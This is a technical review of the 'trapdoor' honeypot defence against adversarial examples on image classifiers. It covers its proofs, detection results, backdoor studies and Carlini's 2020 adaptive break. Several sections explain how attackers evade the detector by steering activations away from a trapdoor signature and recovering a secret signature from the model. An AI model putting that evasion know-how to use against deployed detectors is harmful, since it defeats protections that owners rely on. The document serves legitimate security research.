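where η is the gradient needed to reach the label. The rest of the proof replaces x + Δ with the adversarial input, on the ground that their features are nearly equal.

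The inference does not hold in general. Let L(z) be the loss for yₜ at the point z. The change in loss between the clean image and the trapdoored one is the sum of the slopes along the way:

L(x + Δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(x + sΔ) · Δ ds

Here s runs from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the full pattern. If planting the trapdoor makes the loss fall from 9 to 0.1 along this path, the slope averages −8.9. An attack starts at s = 0, where the slope could also be −8.9, or it could be zero or even positive if the loss falls more steeply later in the path. Even a steep downward slope towards the trapdoor would not guarantee that the attack follows it, because another direction could be steeper.

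Two later steps in the proof also rely on more than the theorem assumes. One step infers from a cosine near 1 that the difference γ between the two activation vectors is small. But (1, 3, 3) and (2, 6, 6) have a cosine of exactly 1, and their difference is as long as the shorter vector. The other step takes γ to be the same for every image, so that it drops out of the derivative. But the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, so γ will usually vary from image to image, and its derivative can be large even if γ is small everywhere.

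The conclusion of Theorem 1 can do without gradients. The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the activations, so the lead of yₜ over another label j is

(wₜ − wⱼ) · g + bₜ − bⱼ

where w and b are that layer's weights and constants. Changing the activations by γ changes this lead by at most ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ · ‖γ‖. If the trapdoored image has a larger lead than that over every other label, the adversarial image gets the label yₜ too. This argument requires the two activation vectors to be close in length as well as direction, but it is otherwise sound. It also makes clear how modest the result is. Two inputs with nearly the same activations get the same label in any network, with or without a trapdoor.

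For a purely linear classifier, the inference from labels to gradients is valid. Adding Δ to an image raises the lead of yₜ over the true label by (wₜ − w_y) · Δ, and the gradient of that lead is wₜ − w_y at every point. A pattern that raises the lead greatly must therefore have a large dot product with the gradient at the clean image.

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, proved a result of this kind for backdoors. Take a linear classifier trained on images to which someone has added a fixed patch P, and suppose that it classifies the clean images correctly with a wide margin. Mu and colleagues give a lower bound on the share of an attack's perturbation r that lies along P. As the margin grows, the bound approaches

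|r along P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1) ≈ 0.38

and it can never be higher than this. For comparison, a random direction in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a share of about 0.014. The attack therefore leans heavily towards the planted pattern. Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the pattern, which is too strong, since the bound allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between them. Still, this is the converse that Shan and colleagues lack, for a model whose gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point.

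### A trapdoored model with almost no pull

Zhang and colleagues use that freedom to build their counterexample from three networks. C is an ordinary, accurate classifier. W is a trapdoor decoder, which reads off which label's trapdoor an image carries. D is a trapdoor detector, whose output is near 0 for a clean image and near 1 for one that carries a trapdoor. The combined model is

M = D · W + (1 − D) · C

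On a clean image D is near 0, so M predicts the same label as C and is just as accurate. On a trapdoored image D is near 1, so M predicts W's label, which is the protected one. M therefore does everything the owner's training objective rewards. The owner could train D and W on clean and trapdoored images or, as Zhang and colleagues point out, design them by hand, because recognising a known pattern is a well-understood problem.

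An attacker who computes gradients through M gets, by the product rule,

∇M = D∇W + (1 − D)∇C + (W − C)∇D

for the output that belongs to each label. Subtracting ∇C leaves the trapdoor's whole contribution:

∇M − ∇C = D(∇W − ∇C) + (W − C)∇D

If D is close to 0 and flat around the clean image, both terms nearly vanish. The attacker then gets the gradient of the ordinary classifier C and finds the same adversarial examples as on a model without trapdoors. These may not activate the trapdoor's neurons, in which case the detector would not flag them.

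How flat D is at a clean image matters as much as how small it is. Two versions of D show why, where s again measures how much of the pattern is present. One rises in a straight line, D = s. The other stays low and then rises sharply in the middle, D = 1/(1 + e^−40(s − 0.5)). Both are practically 0 on clean images and 1 on trapdoored ones, so both satisfy the training objective. At the clean image, however, the straight version has a slope of 1 and the sharp version a slope of about 0.00000008.

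Suppose C gives the attacker's target label a probability of 0.02, W gives it 0.10, and the gradient of C has size 0.05 in some direction unrelated to the trapdoor. With the straight version, the term (W − C)∇D has size 0.08 and points toward the trapdoor, so the attack moves mainly in that direction. With the sharp version, the term is smaller than a hundred-millionth, so the trapdoor has practically no effect on the attack. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels would not easily find the switch by chance either, because the sharp version of D has only reached 0.0005 if they cover 31% of the way to the pattern.

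The counterexample may fail for targeted attacks. FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so the effect of the trapdoor's terms depends on their size relative to ∇C. A confident classifier may give the target label a probability of one in ten billion. The gradient of such a probability is also tiny, and even the sharp version of D could outweigh it. The counterexample still holds if D outputs exactly 0 below a threshold, because ∇M then equals ∇C on clean images for every label. Common networks can compute such a function because their neurons output exactly 0 for any negative input.

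Zhang and colleagues checked their version on 10,000 MNIST test images, using a decoder for a pattern that is added to the image. For each of the two terms in the sum, D · W and (1 − D) · C, they plotted the distributions of the output's size and the size of the loss gradient for the true label. The term containing C dominated on both measures. They concluded that the trapdoors would contribute nothing to an attack on this model and that the detector could not catch it.

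The measurement supports this conclusion but does not settle it. Zhang and colleagues ran no attack on the model and report no detection rate for it. They used the gradient for the true label, which an untargeted attack follows, whereas Shan and colleagues mostly tested targeted attacks. The way they split the model also makes the result harder to interpret. The gradient of the half containing C, (1 − D) · C, includes the term −C∇D, which comes from the trapdoor detector, so a steep D would have made this half look large as well. The algebra is stronger evidence than the plots, because if D has a true threshold, the conclusion follows without any measurement.

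The counterexample also led Zhang and colleagues to reject one design for the defence they proposed in the same paper. That design combined their classifier with a watermark decoder through a weight that depends on the strength of the watermark, as in M. They added the two outputs instead. Unlike the training objective of a trapdoor, their attractors place a condition on the gradient itself.

### What ordinary training produces

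M rules out any proof that attacks must follow the trapdoor simply because the model has learned it. The training objective evaluates the model only at x and at x + Δ, and M does as well there as any other model. But nobody would build M on purpose, and training a single network on clean and trapdoored images probably leads to something else. M also does not help an attacker, who cannot swap it for the owner's model.

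There is also reason to think that trained networks differ from M. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If so, a network's response to the pattern should grow fairly steadily as the pattern gets stronger, as in the straight version of D, and the pull would reach the clean image. This needs to be tested by experiment, and research on backdoors has produced conflicting answers.

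Mu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 models with ordinary backdoors, which nobody had designed to attract attacks. More than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target label, whichever label that was, compared with about 11% for each of the nine wrong labels on models without a backdoor. The adversarial examples also produced internal features close to those of images carrying the trigger. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes the same resemblance and suggests that it arises because planting a backdoor creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and attacks are especially likely to activate those neurons.

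Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They planted four kinds of backdoor in a ResNet-18 network, and untargeted PGD attacks ended at the planted label less often than at most other labels. With WaNet, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image, which Mu and colleagues had also used, only 1.03% of attacks ended at the planted label. Part of the difference may come from weak planting, since warping an image fooled this network only 60% of the time. But the BadNets patch worked 97% of the time, and attacks did not favour its label either. Abad and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary between labels, and that for most images the planted region is not the nearest.

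Targeted attacks aim for a label fixed in advance. When that was the planted label, attacks at 8/255 reached it in 97% to 99% of attempts for three of the four backdoors. As Abad and colleagues note, this does not show whether the attacks used the backdoor. An attack can make the network classify a cat as a dog through the planted shortcut or through features that the network associates with dogs. The trapdoor experiments have the same limitation, because attacks succeeded about as often on models without trapdoors.

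Identifying the route requires looking inside the network. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, did this for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between images with and without the trigger. The resulting direction resembles a trapdoor signature, except that subtracting the clean image removes what the two images share. They then ran PGD at 8/255 on clean images and measured how far each attack moved the activations in that direction.

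The answer depended on the trigger. For two invisible triggers, WaNet and BPP, attacks that reached the planted label moved along the planted direction from the middle layers onwards. For a visible BadNets patch, the similarity to the planted direction appeared only in the last layers and stayed lower. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that similarity to the attacks having reached the same label. They explain the difference between triggers by the attack budget, because an attack restricted to invisible changes can imitate an invisible trigger but not a visible patch. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, few attacks reached the planted label, at most 4.1% for WaNet. The preference that Mu and colleagues saw may therefore occur mainly on datasets with few classes.

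A trapdoor falls between these cases because the square is faint to the eye but changes many pixels by more than 8 levels. The closest match in these tests is the blended trigger, which mixes a fixed pattern into the whole image using the same formula as trapdoors. Only 0.2% of the attacks on CIFAR-100 reached its label, below the 1% expected if attacks were spread evenly across labels, and their activations mostly behaved like those for the patch. This is evidence against assuming that every blended pattern attracts attacks. It is weaker evidence about the trapdoor paper's models, which were convolutional networks facing attacks aimed at the protected label.

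Shan and colleagues compared the activations of adversarial inputs with the trapdoor's signature. On a traffic-sign model with one trapdoor, inputs from all six attacks were visibly more similar to the signature than clean images were. On the same kind of model without a trapdoor, adversarial and clean inputs differed little in similarity. The CIFAR-10 and face models showed much the same pattern.

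The comparison with a trapdoor-free model does not fully establish that attacks follow the trapdoor. In the trapdoored model, the adversarial inputs and the images used to compute the signature share a label, so their activations just before the softmax layer would overlap somewhat whatever route the attack took. In the trapdoor-free model, the pattern does not lead to that label, so this source of overlap is absent. However, signatures from layers well before the network determines a label also caught nearly all the CW attacks on the traffic signs. A shared label alone would not easily explain that, so in this model the attacks probably did follow the trapdoor.

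## Tests against unaware attackers and attempts to remove the trapdoor

The trapdoor detector caught nearly all adversarial examples from attackers who did not know about it. Shan and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, CIFAR-10 pictures and YouTube faces, using six attacks and a false positive rate of 5%. In every test, the detector caught at least 93.8% of the examples when one label was protected and at least 94.0% when every label had a trapdoor.

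Every attack targeted a label that had a trapdoor. In the tests with one protected label, Shan and colleagues protected each label in turn and averaged the results, but for the face data they used a sample of 100 of the 1,283 people. PGD, BPDA, SPSA and FGSM could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, while CW and Elastic Net had no fixed limit. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks made the model output the target label in more than 90% of attempts, so the detector was tested mostly on attacks that worked.

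The six attacks effectively include PGD twice. BPDA is designed to get past components that lack a usable gradient, and a trapdoored model has no such components, so in these tests BPDA amounts to a second run of PGD, although Shan and colleagues call it the strongest known attack. Their PGD was also limited by its small steps. It took 100 steps of 0.1 levels each, so a pixel could move the full 8 levels only if nearly every step moved it in the same direction.

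An earlier version of the paper lists the detection rates for each attack, and its lowest figures match those of the 2020 version after rounding. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the detector caught when every label had a trapdoor. The face results come from a smaller network than the 2020 version used.

| Dataset | CW | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
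| MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YouTube Face | 94.0% | 100% | 96.1% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 100% |

The lowest rate on each dataset is for CW or Elastic Net, the two attacks that look for the smallest change that works. An early version of the paper shows the changes these attacks made to images when targeting models with one trapdoor. The changes resembled the planted square with some pixels missing, whereas PGD's changes covered the whole image. Shan and colleagues attribute the missing pixels to CW's penalty on large changes. They add that the square has to work on every image, while an attack needs only enough of it to fool the model on one.

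If that is right, more confident attacks should be easier to detect, and they were. CW has a confidence setting that sets how far the target label's score must exceed the others before the attack counts as a success. As Shan and colleagues raised this setting from 0 to 100, the detection rate rose, reaching 100% at settings above 80. They suggest that a confident attack is less likely to get stuck in a local minimum of the loss and more likely to follow the trapdoor. Confident attacks may also be easier to detect simply because they strongly activate the neurons that the trapdoor signature shares with any input that has the target label.

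### The cost of 1,283 trapdoors

The face model was the hardest test because it had to learn 1,283 different patterns. In an early version of the paper, which used three attacks, detection with all labels protected fell as low as about 77%, with the worst results on faces. The average cosine similarity between clean and trapdoored inputs rose from 0.06 with one trapdoor to 0.48 with all of them, which left much less room for a threshold between the two groups. Later versions report at least 94% detection on faces. The 2020 version also replaced the original small network, which took images of 55 by 47 pixels, with a ResNet-50 that has over 25 million parameters and takes images of 224 by 224. A larger network plausibly has more room to keep the trapdoors apart, but Shan and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement came from its size.

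Planting a trapdoor for every label reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 1.04 percentage points. The largest drop was on traffic signs, from 97.3% to 96.3%. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.8% on faces, from 99.2% to 98.6% on digits, and from 87.3% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model was weak even without trapdoors, since ordinary models for that dataset reach about 95%.

The detector flags 5% of clean images, including many that the classifier would have labelled correctly. If the owner rejects every flagged image, this loss is about five times the largest drop in accuracy caused by the training.

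### Comparison with other detectors

Shan and colleagues first compared trapdoors with two other detectors. Feature squeezing smooths the image and checks whether the classifier's probabilities change much. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates the number of directions in which activations spread out around an input, which tends to differ between clean and adversarial inputs. The table gives each detector's lowest AUC across the six attacks, with all labels protected.

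| Dataset | Feature squeezing | LID | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GTSRB | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| YouTube Face | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Feature squeezing did well against CW and Elastic Net on every dataset but poorly against PGD, BPDA and FGSM on colour images. Shan and colleagues note that the smoothing step they took from the original work does not suit colour images, which partly explains the low scores. Trapdoors had the advantage of needing no redesign from one dataset to the next. LID was more consistent than feature squeezing but failed against high-confidence attacks, catching fewer than 2% of CW examples on all four datasets when the confidence setting was 50.

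The 2020 version compares detection rates at 5% false positives and adds MagNet, a detector that Carlini and Wagner had found not to be robust in 2017. LID's lowest rate is 67% in the table but 72% in the text. The printed average for feature squeezing on traffic signs is 90%, but the six rates behind it average 80%. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking, since the trapdoor detector's lowest rate was 94%.

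Outperforming these detectors is a modest achievement. Feature squeezing and LID were among the 14 detectors that Tramèr re-examined, and their published results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. For LID on MNIST, the implied classifier was robust on at least 99% of images at an L2 distance where the best real classifier was robust on 72%. Tramèr attributes such results mainly to researchers testing against a few fixed attacks and treating the outcome as robustness to all attacks.

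The trapdoor results also look slightly too good by Tramèr's measure. On CIFAR-10, the earlier version reports that the detector missed no PGD examples at 8/255, with 5% false positives and an ordinary error rate of 12.6%. Subtracting both rates from 100% leaves about 82%. If PGD were the strongest possible attack, these results would imply a classifier that is robust on 82% of images at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best one known at the time. The comparison is rough because Shan and colleagues used only targeted attacks. Still, it would be surprising if a few faint squares did better than years of work on adversarial training. It is more likely that a stronger attack would evade the detector.

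### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even for a detector that catches 94% of attacks and flags only 5% of clean images. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, it catches 94 of them but also flags 4,995 clean images, so only 1.8% of its alarms are real. If one image in ten were adversarial, about two thirds of its alarms would be real.

Security researchers call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer intrusion detection in 2000, arguing that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in a hundred, and only a few got down to one in a thousand. Even people who know about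 the problem can underestimate it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected when they ran it on live data.

In the example above, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. The main trapdoor results do not show how many attacks the detector would catch at that rate. An AUC of 0.98 does not show this either, because it also covers false positive rates that no owner would accept. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the AUC only over practical false positive rates and also reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real.

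A false positive rate of 0.1% would be hard even to measure for a model with many trapdoors. The face data contain 64,150 test images, or about 50 for each person. An owner who sets each person's threshold from that person's clean images can aim for 5%, which is two or three images out of 50. To aim for 0.1%, the owner would need thousands of images of each person.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the owner does with them. A service that unlocks a door can request another photograph with little inconvenience, but a car that reads traffic signs has to decide at once, and ignoring one clean sign in 20 could be dangerous. Missed attacks also add up, so an unaware attacker who sends 100 adversarial images to a detector that catches 94% should expect about six to get through.

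### Cleaning a copy of the model

An attacker who has the model's weights and knows it contains trapdoors can try to remove the trapdoors from a private copy. The owner's service still runs the trapdoored model and the detector. The attacker hopes that adversarial examples made on the cleaned copy will exploit natural weaknesses and also fool the service's model without activating the trapdoor's neurons. This works only if the attacker succeeds in removing the trapdoors and the examples transfer well to the service's model.

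An attacker could try to remove the trapdoor with methods designed for removing backdoors. One such method, pruning, deletes neurons that ordinary images seldom activate, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. Shan and colleagues found that pruning did not get attackers past the defence. The trapdoor's effect is probably spread widely through the network, as their signature tests suggested, so an attacker could not easily remove it without damaging the rest of the model.

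Neural Cleanse, a scanner for backdoors, searches for the smallest pattern that sends images to each label. A label that needs a much smaller pattern than the others probably has a backdoor. Because the scanner looks for outliers, it stops working when too many labels have backdoors. Its inventors put the limit at 36.9% of labels, which a model with a trapdoor for every label far exceeds. On all four datasets, such models scored between 1.3 and 1.76 on the scanner's anomaly index, below the recommended threshold of 2. A model with a single trapdoor is easier to detect because its protected label is an outlier.

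Unlearning is more direct, but the attacker has to know the exact pattern. They blend it into images, label these correctly and train their copy of the model further until the pattern has no effect. Shan and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows the pattern can do this. The researchers made adversarial examples on the cleaned models and tested them on the trapdoored originals, where between 0% and 6.7% worked, depending on the attack and the dataset.

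Finally, Shan and colleagues gave the attacker the original model without a trapdoor, the best result that an attempt at removal could achieve. At most 3% of the adversarial examples generated on this model worked on the trapdoored version. Both transfer tests covered traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces, but not MNIST. The low rates surprised Shan and colleagues, who concluded that planting a trapdoor changes the model enough to destroy transfer between the two versions.

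### Did the trapdoor stop the transfer?

Targeted adversarial examples rarely transfer even between ordinary models. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) measured an average targeted transfer rate of only 2% in an experiment without trapdoors. Showing that trapdoors block transfer would require measuring transfer between two clean models trained separately on the same data. If that rate were also only 3%, the low transfer would not be evidence that the trapdoor had an effect. The generally low transfer rate between models is a less plausible explanation for the unlearning result, because the cleaned copy started from the trapdoored model's weights and one would expect the two to share many weaknesses.

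Transfer rates also depend on how one counts. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the rate for an attack A made on model F and tried on model G as

P[ G(A(x)) ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y and F(A(x)) ≠ y ]

This definition counts only images that both models initially label correctly and on which the attack fools F. The definition for targeted attacks uses the target label instead. If the attack didn't have to fool F, one that often fails on F would seem to transfer badly even if every success carried over to the other model. That can explain little of the result for the original clean models, since nearly all attacks on models without trapdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even if the 3% counted every attempt, the rate among successful attempts would be only about 3.3%.

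The choice of attack matters much more. The six attacks in the trapdoor tests aim to fool the model they run on, and researchers have since built others to produce examples that transfer to other models. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports that 87.8% of its targeted examples transferred from a ResNet-50 to a VGG19, a network with a different design. Against a model trained to resist attacks, its rate was 24.2%, compared with about 1% or less for two earlier methods. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) raised the transfer rate of a basic attack from 11.3% to 50.3% between another pair of ordinary networks. No one appears to have tried such methods on a trapdoored model, so the 3% result for 2020 attacks may not hold for current ones.

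Attackers who accept any wrong label have a further advantage because untargeted examples transfer more easily, partly because different models have similar decision boundaries around an image's original class. The removal tests don't cover this case. The detector would probably miss an untargeted example made on a clean model, since nothing in that model pushes the example toward the trapdoor.

### Substitute models

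Attackers without the model's weights can send it images, train a substitute model on the labels it returns, and craft adversarial examples on the substitute to use against the original. Shan and colleagues tried this transfer attack against traffic-sign models with one protected label. The substitutes consistently inherited the trapdoor, and the detector reliably caught the adversarial examples made on them.

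Shan and colleagues argue that a substitute must closely resemble the target for its adversarial examples to transfer, but that the closer it gets, the more likely it is to pick up the trapdoor too. This argument applies to substitutes trained on the service's answers. A substitute trained on independently labelled images has no trapdoor to inherit, so an attacker who uses one depends on the kind of transfer that the clean-model test measured.

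### Later checks

These experiments used images no larger than 224 by 224 pixels, and the largest network was a ResNet-50. They did not include vision transformers or a large, varied photograph dataset such as ImageNet. The code that Shan and colleagues released supports only MNIST and CIFAR-10, so anyone repeating the traffic-sign and face experiments has to rebuild them.

No one appears to have published a full replication. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original findings without adding a test. *Trap-MID* (2024) uses trapdoors to mislead attackers who try to reconstruct a model's training images, so it does not test whether trapdoors catch adversarial examples. In the one small independent measurement against an unaware attacker, reported in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski,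 Hingun and colleagues (2021) ran FGSM at 8/255 on the original CIFAR-10 model. They measured an AUC of 0.994 for the detector, which agrees with the published results for FGSM, the simplest of the six attacks.

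## Why the detector fails against attackers who know of it

An attacker who knows how the trapdoor detector works can get nearly every adversarial example past its basic version. For a protected label yₜ with signature S and threshold φ, the detector protects an image x only if

cos(g(x′), S) > φ for every x′ within the budget that the model wrongly labels yₜ

An attacker needs only one adversarial example that avoids the trapdoor. Training does not rule such examples out, because its objective covers only the clean input x and the input with the trapdoor added, x + Δ. Planting a trapdoor therefore adds one weakness and can leave all the natural ones in place. Shan and colleagues hypothesise that planting more trapdoors might remove some natural adversarial examples.

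A useful detector has to accept most clean pictures of stop signs, so some activation vectors must lead to the label "stop sign" without resembling the signature. In the earlier three-neuron example, the signature was (0, 3, 4) and the threshold 0.80. Suppose the last layer gives "stop sign" a lead of 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 3 over the true label, where the a's are the three activations. Activations equal to the signature give a lead of 4. The activations (5, 1, 0) give a lead of 8, but their similarity to the signature is only 0.12, well below the threshold. An attacker needs a small change to the pixels that produces activations like these. Whether such a change exists within 8 brightness levels has to be tested by experiment, but Tramèr and colleagues had already got past other detectors by imitating the activations of clean images.

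The detector also reduces each input to one number, its similarity to the signature, so two inputs with the same similarity get the same verdict however much their activations otherwise differ. This number changes smoothly as the pixels change, so an attacker who knows the signature can work out which changes make an input look less suspicious. Before anyone had broken the defence, a reviewer for another security conference, IEEE S&P, warned that attackers who had the monitoring system could tell when it was about to catch them and would defeat it. The conference rejected the paper in January 2020, and Shan and colleagues later printed the reviews.

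Keeping the signature secret gives little protection, because an attacker can recover it from the model. The trapdoor is designed to make ordinary attacks produce activations like the signature, and anyone who has the model can run those attacks. The better the trapdoor works, the more closely the resulting activations match the signature. If the owner plants a new trapdoor and the new model also becomes public, attackers can recover the new signature in the same way. Another reviewer had raised a related worry, that an attacker might recognise the trapdoor by its unusual activations. Shan and colleagues responded by testing an attacker who knew every detail of the trapdoor, and concluded that even this attacker could not avoid it.

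An attacker who accepts any wrong label has more ways to evade the detector than one who needs a specific label, because the search can settle on whichever wrong label is easiest to reach without resembling that label's trapdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) states that the defence works only against targeted attacks. That is probably too strong for a model with a trapdoor on every label, since the detector would still compare the input with the signature for whichever wrong label the model produced.

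### The break of September 2020

After CCS accepted the trapdoor paper, Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain offered to test the defence, and Shan and colleagues gave him their code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports that the basic version was completely ineffective. His attacker knew the signature and stayed within the original budget of 8/255. His first attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and an improved attack reduced it to 0.02. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. Carlini does not name the dataset.

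The improved attack pushed the similarity well below what is normal for clean images. The owner could also flag unusually low similarities, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary value instead, because the test depends on one number that the attacker can compute.

Carlini also broke the defence without knowing the signature, by exploiting the leak. This attack matters more for the trapdoor paper's claims, because the detector is secret in its threat model. But he gives no separate detection figures for it.

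Carlini took two and a half hours to get from first opening the code to the final break, and he published a recording of the whole session. He described his attacks as simple modifications of well-known methods and regretted that such breaks offer few general lessons.

### Why the authors' own test had missed it

Shan and colleagues had tried an attack with the same two goals, fooling the classifier and avoiding the signature. On traffic signs, it lowered the detection rate only to 76.6% at 5% false positives, and it changed the images 6.3 times as much, in L2 distance, as an attack without the second goal. (Carlini quotes the 76.6% as an AUC of 0.76, but Shan and colleagues give it as a detection rate.) Carlini writes that he could not explain why this attack failed when his first one, which combined the two goals in the same way, succeeded.

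Bryniarski and colleagues, a group that included Carlini, later gave a general reason why such tests mislead. The usual approach adds the two goals into one score, with a weight that sets how much the second counts, and a search then minimises the total. A low total can hide a complete failure on one of the goals. Suppose an attack succeeds if the loss for the target label is below 0.69, which means the model gives that label a probability above one half, and the similarity to the signature is below 0.80. The search can reach three candidates:

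| Candidate | Loss | Similarity | Outcome | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 2 | Total at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | detected | 1.00 | 1.95 | 2.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | succeeds | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.10 | does not fool the model | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.30 |

Candidate B gets past the defence, but it has the lowest total only for weights between about 1.6 and 2.8. A researcher who used a weight of 1 or 3 would conclude that the attack fails and might credit the defence. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the search uses up its budget on a goal it has already met. The right range of weights isn't known in advance, and it can shift during the search so that no single weight works throughout.

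A poorly chosen weight could plausibly explain the trapdoor result, though nobody has confirmed this. The two tests also differed in other ways. Shan and colleagues tested a detector that compared a random set of neurons, which the attacker had to guess, while Carlini attacked a version without this protection. Shan and colleagues also remark that Carlini's attacks ran far longer than their own usual experiments, which stopped when the search seemed to have converged, but they considered that much computation reasonable for an attacker.

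In another test, Shan and colleagues tried to steer the CW attack away from the trapdoor by removing its penalty on the size of changes. The detection rate on traffic signs fell by less than ten percentage points, while the changes grew more than tenfold. They took this as evidence that the defence was robust. But an attacker with no limit on size could replace the picture with a clean photograph of the target sign, which the model would label as the target and the detector would usually accept. The attack often missed examples that certainly exist, so the result is weak evidence of robustness. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had already listed the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign, because such an attack should always succeed.

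A more informative test would continue until an unlimited attack succeeds almost every time. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already undergone adaptive tests, so including such a test is not enough. Testers have to want the attack to succeed and look for the reasons when it fails.

### Can two examples cap the detection rate at 50%?

Carlini also made a more general argument against the detector. Suppose an attacker finds two adversarial examples for the same image whose activation vectors are orthogonal (their cosine similarity is 0), and picks one at random. Carlini argues that the detector's true positive rate then cannot exceed 50%, because one signature cannot resemble two orthogonal vectors.

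This holds only if the threshold is high enough. For two orthogonal vectors u and v and any signature S,

cos²(u, S) + cos²(v, S) ≤ 1

This is Pythagoras's theorem applied to the part of S that lies in the plane of u and v. If both similarities exceed the threshold φ, the left side is greater than 2φ², so φ must be below 1/√2 (about 0.71). At a threshold of 0.71 or more, the detector can therefore flag at most one of the two examples, and the 50% limit holds.

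With a threshold below 0.71, the detector can flag both examples. Suppose u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and S = (1, 1). The signature S lies halfway between u and v, with a similarity of 0.707 to each, so a threshold of 0.60 would catch both examples and the detection rate could be 100%. Carlini's report does not state this condition. The real threshold may well be below 0.71, because it depends on the similarities of clean images, which averaged only 0.06 in the early face model with one trapdoor.

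The argument can be repaired if the attacker has more examples. For any number of mutually orthogonal vectors, the squared similarities to S add up to at most 1, so the number of examples the detector flags must be less than 1/φ². At a threshold of 0.50, that means at most three. An attacker who chose at random among ten such examples would be detected at most 30% of the time. Finding ten is harder than finding two, though, and Carlini does not report finding even a pair. In layers where activations are never negative, orthogonal vectors cannot share any active neurons, so the attacker would need several examples that produce the same label using entirely separate sets of neurons.

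The limit also depends on the detector having one signature per label. If a label had two trapdoors, each of the two orthogonal examples could match a different signature, and the detector could catch both even at a high threshold. The argument also does not apply if the two examples produce different wrong labels, because the detector then compares them with different signatures.

### Random neurons and extra trapdoors

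Shan and colleagues added Carlini's attacks to the final version of their paper, acknowledged that the attacks broke the basic defence, and proposed two countermeasures. The owner can make the detector compare a random subset of neurons and keep changing that subset. The owner can also plant several trapdoors for each label.

On MNIST, an attacker who knew the trapdoor signature succeeded in nearly 90% of attempts against the basic version of the defence. When the detector sampled only 5% of the neurons, the success rate fell to about 40%, and extra trapdoors lowered it little further. Against an attacker who did not know the signature, sampling neurons and adding trapdoors together brought the success rate below 40%.

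Checking random subsets of neurons helps the detector when an attacker has disguised an input by changing only a few neurons. For example, if the signature is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and an adversarial input has activations (1, 1, 1, 1, 6), the large fifth value lowers the similarity to 0.32, and the input might pass. If the subset leaves out the fifth neuron, the similarity is exactly 1 and the detector flags the input. Shan and colleagues expected attacks to avoid the trapdoor in this greedy way, so that adding or dropping a few neurons would change the outcome.

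Checking a random subset of neurons does not help against an input that reaches the label through neurons outside the trapdoor's signature. If the signature involves only the first 50 neurons of a layer and the input activates only the other 50, the two will not resemble each other on any subset. Randomness makes it harder to disguise an attack that uses the trapdoor, but the model still has natural weaknesses that let an attack avoid the trapdoor. That may be why a substantial share of the attacks still succeeded.

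Extra trapdoors address the natural weaknesses more directly by covering more of the activation space, but each new signature can also flag clean images. If an owner tested every input against five signatures, and each independently flagged 5% of clean images, the detector would reject about 23% of clean images. Keeping the total at 5% would require stricter thresholds, which would let more attacks through.

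An attack success rate of 40% is still high for a security measure. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, unless the owner blocked them after the first alarm. MNIST is also the easiest of the four datasets. In Tramèr's comparison, an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with no detector labelled 94% of digits correctly when an attack could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. That is eight times the 8-level budget that Shan and colleagues used in their main tests.

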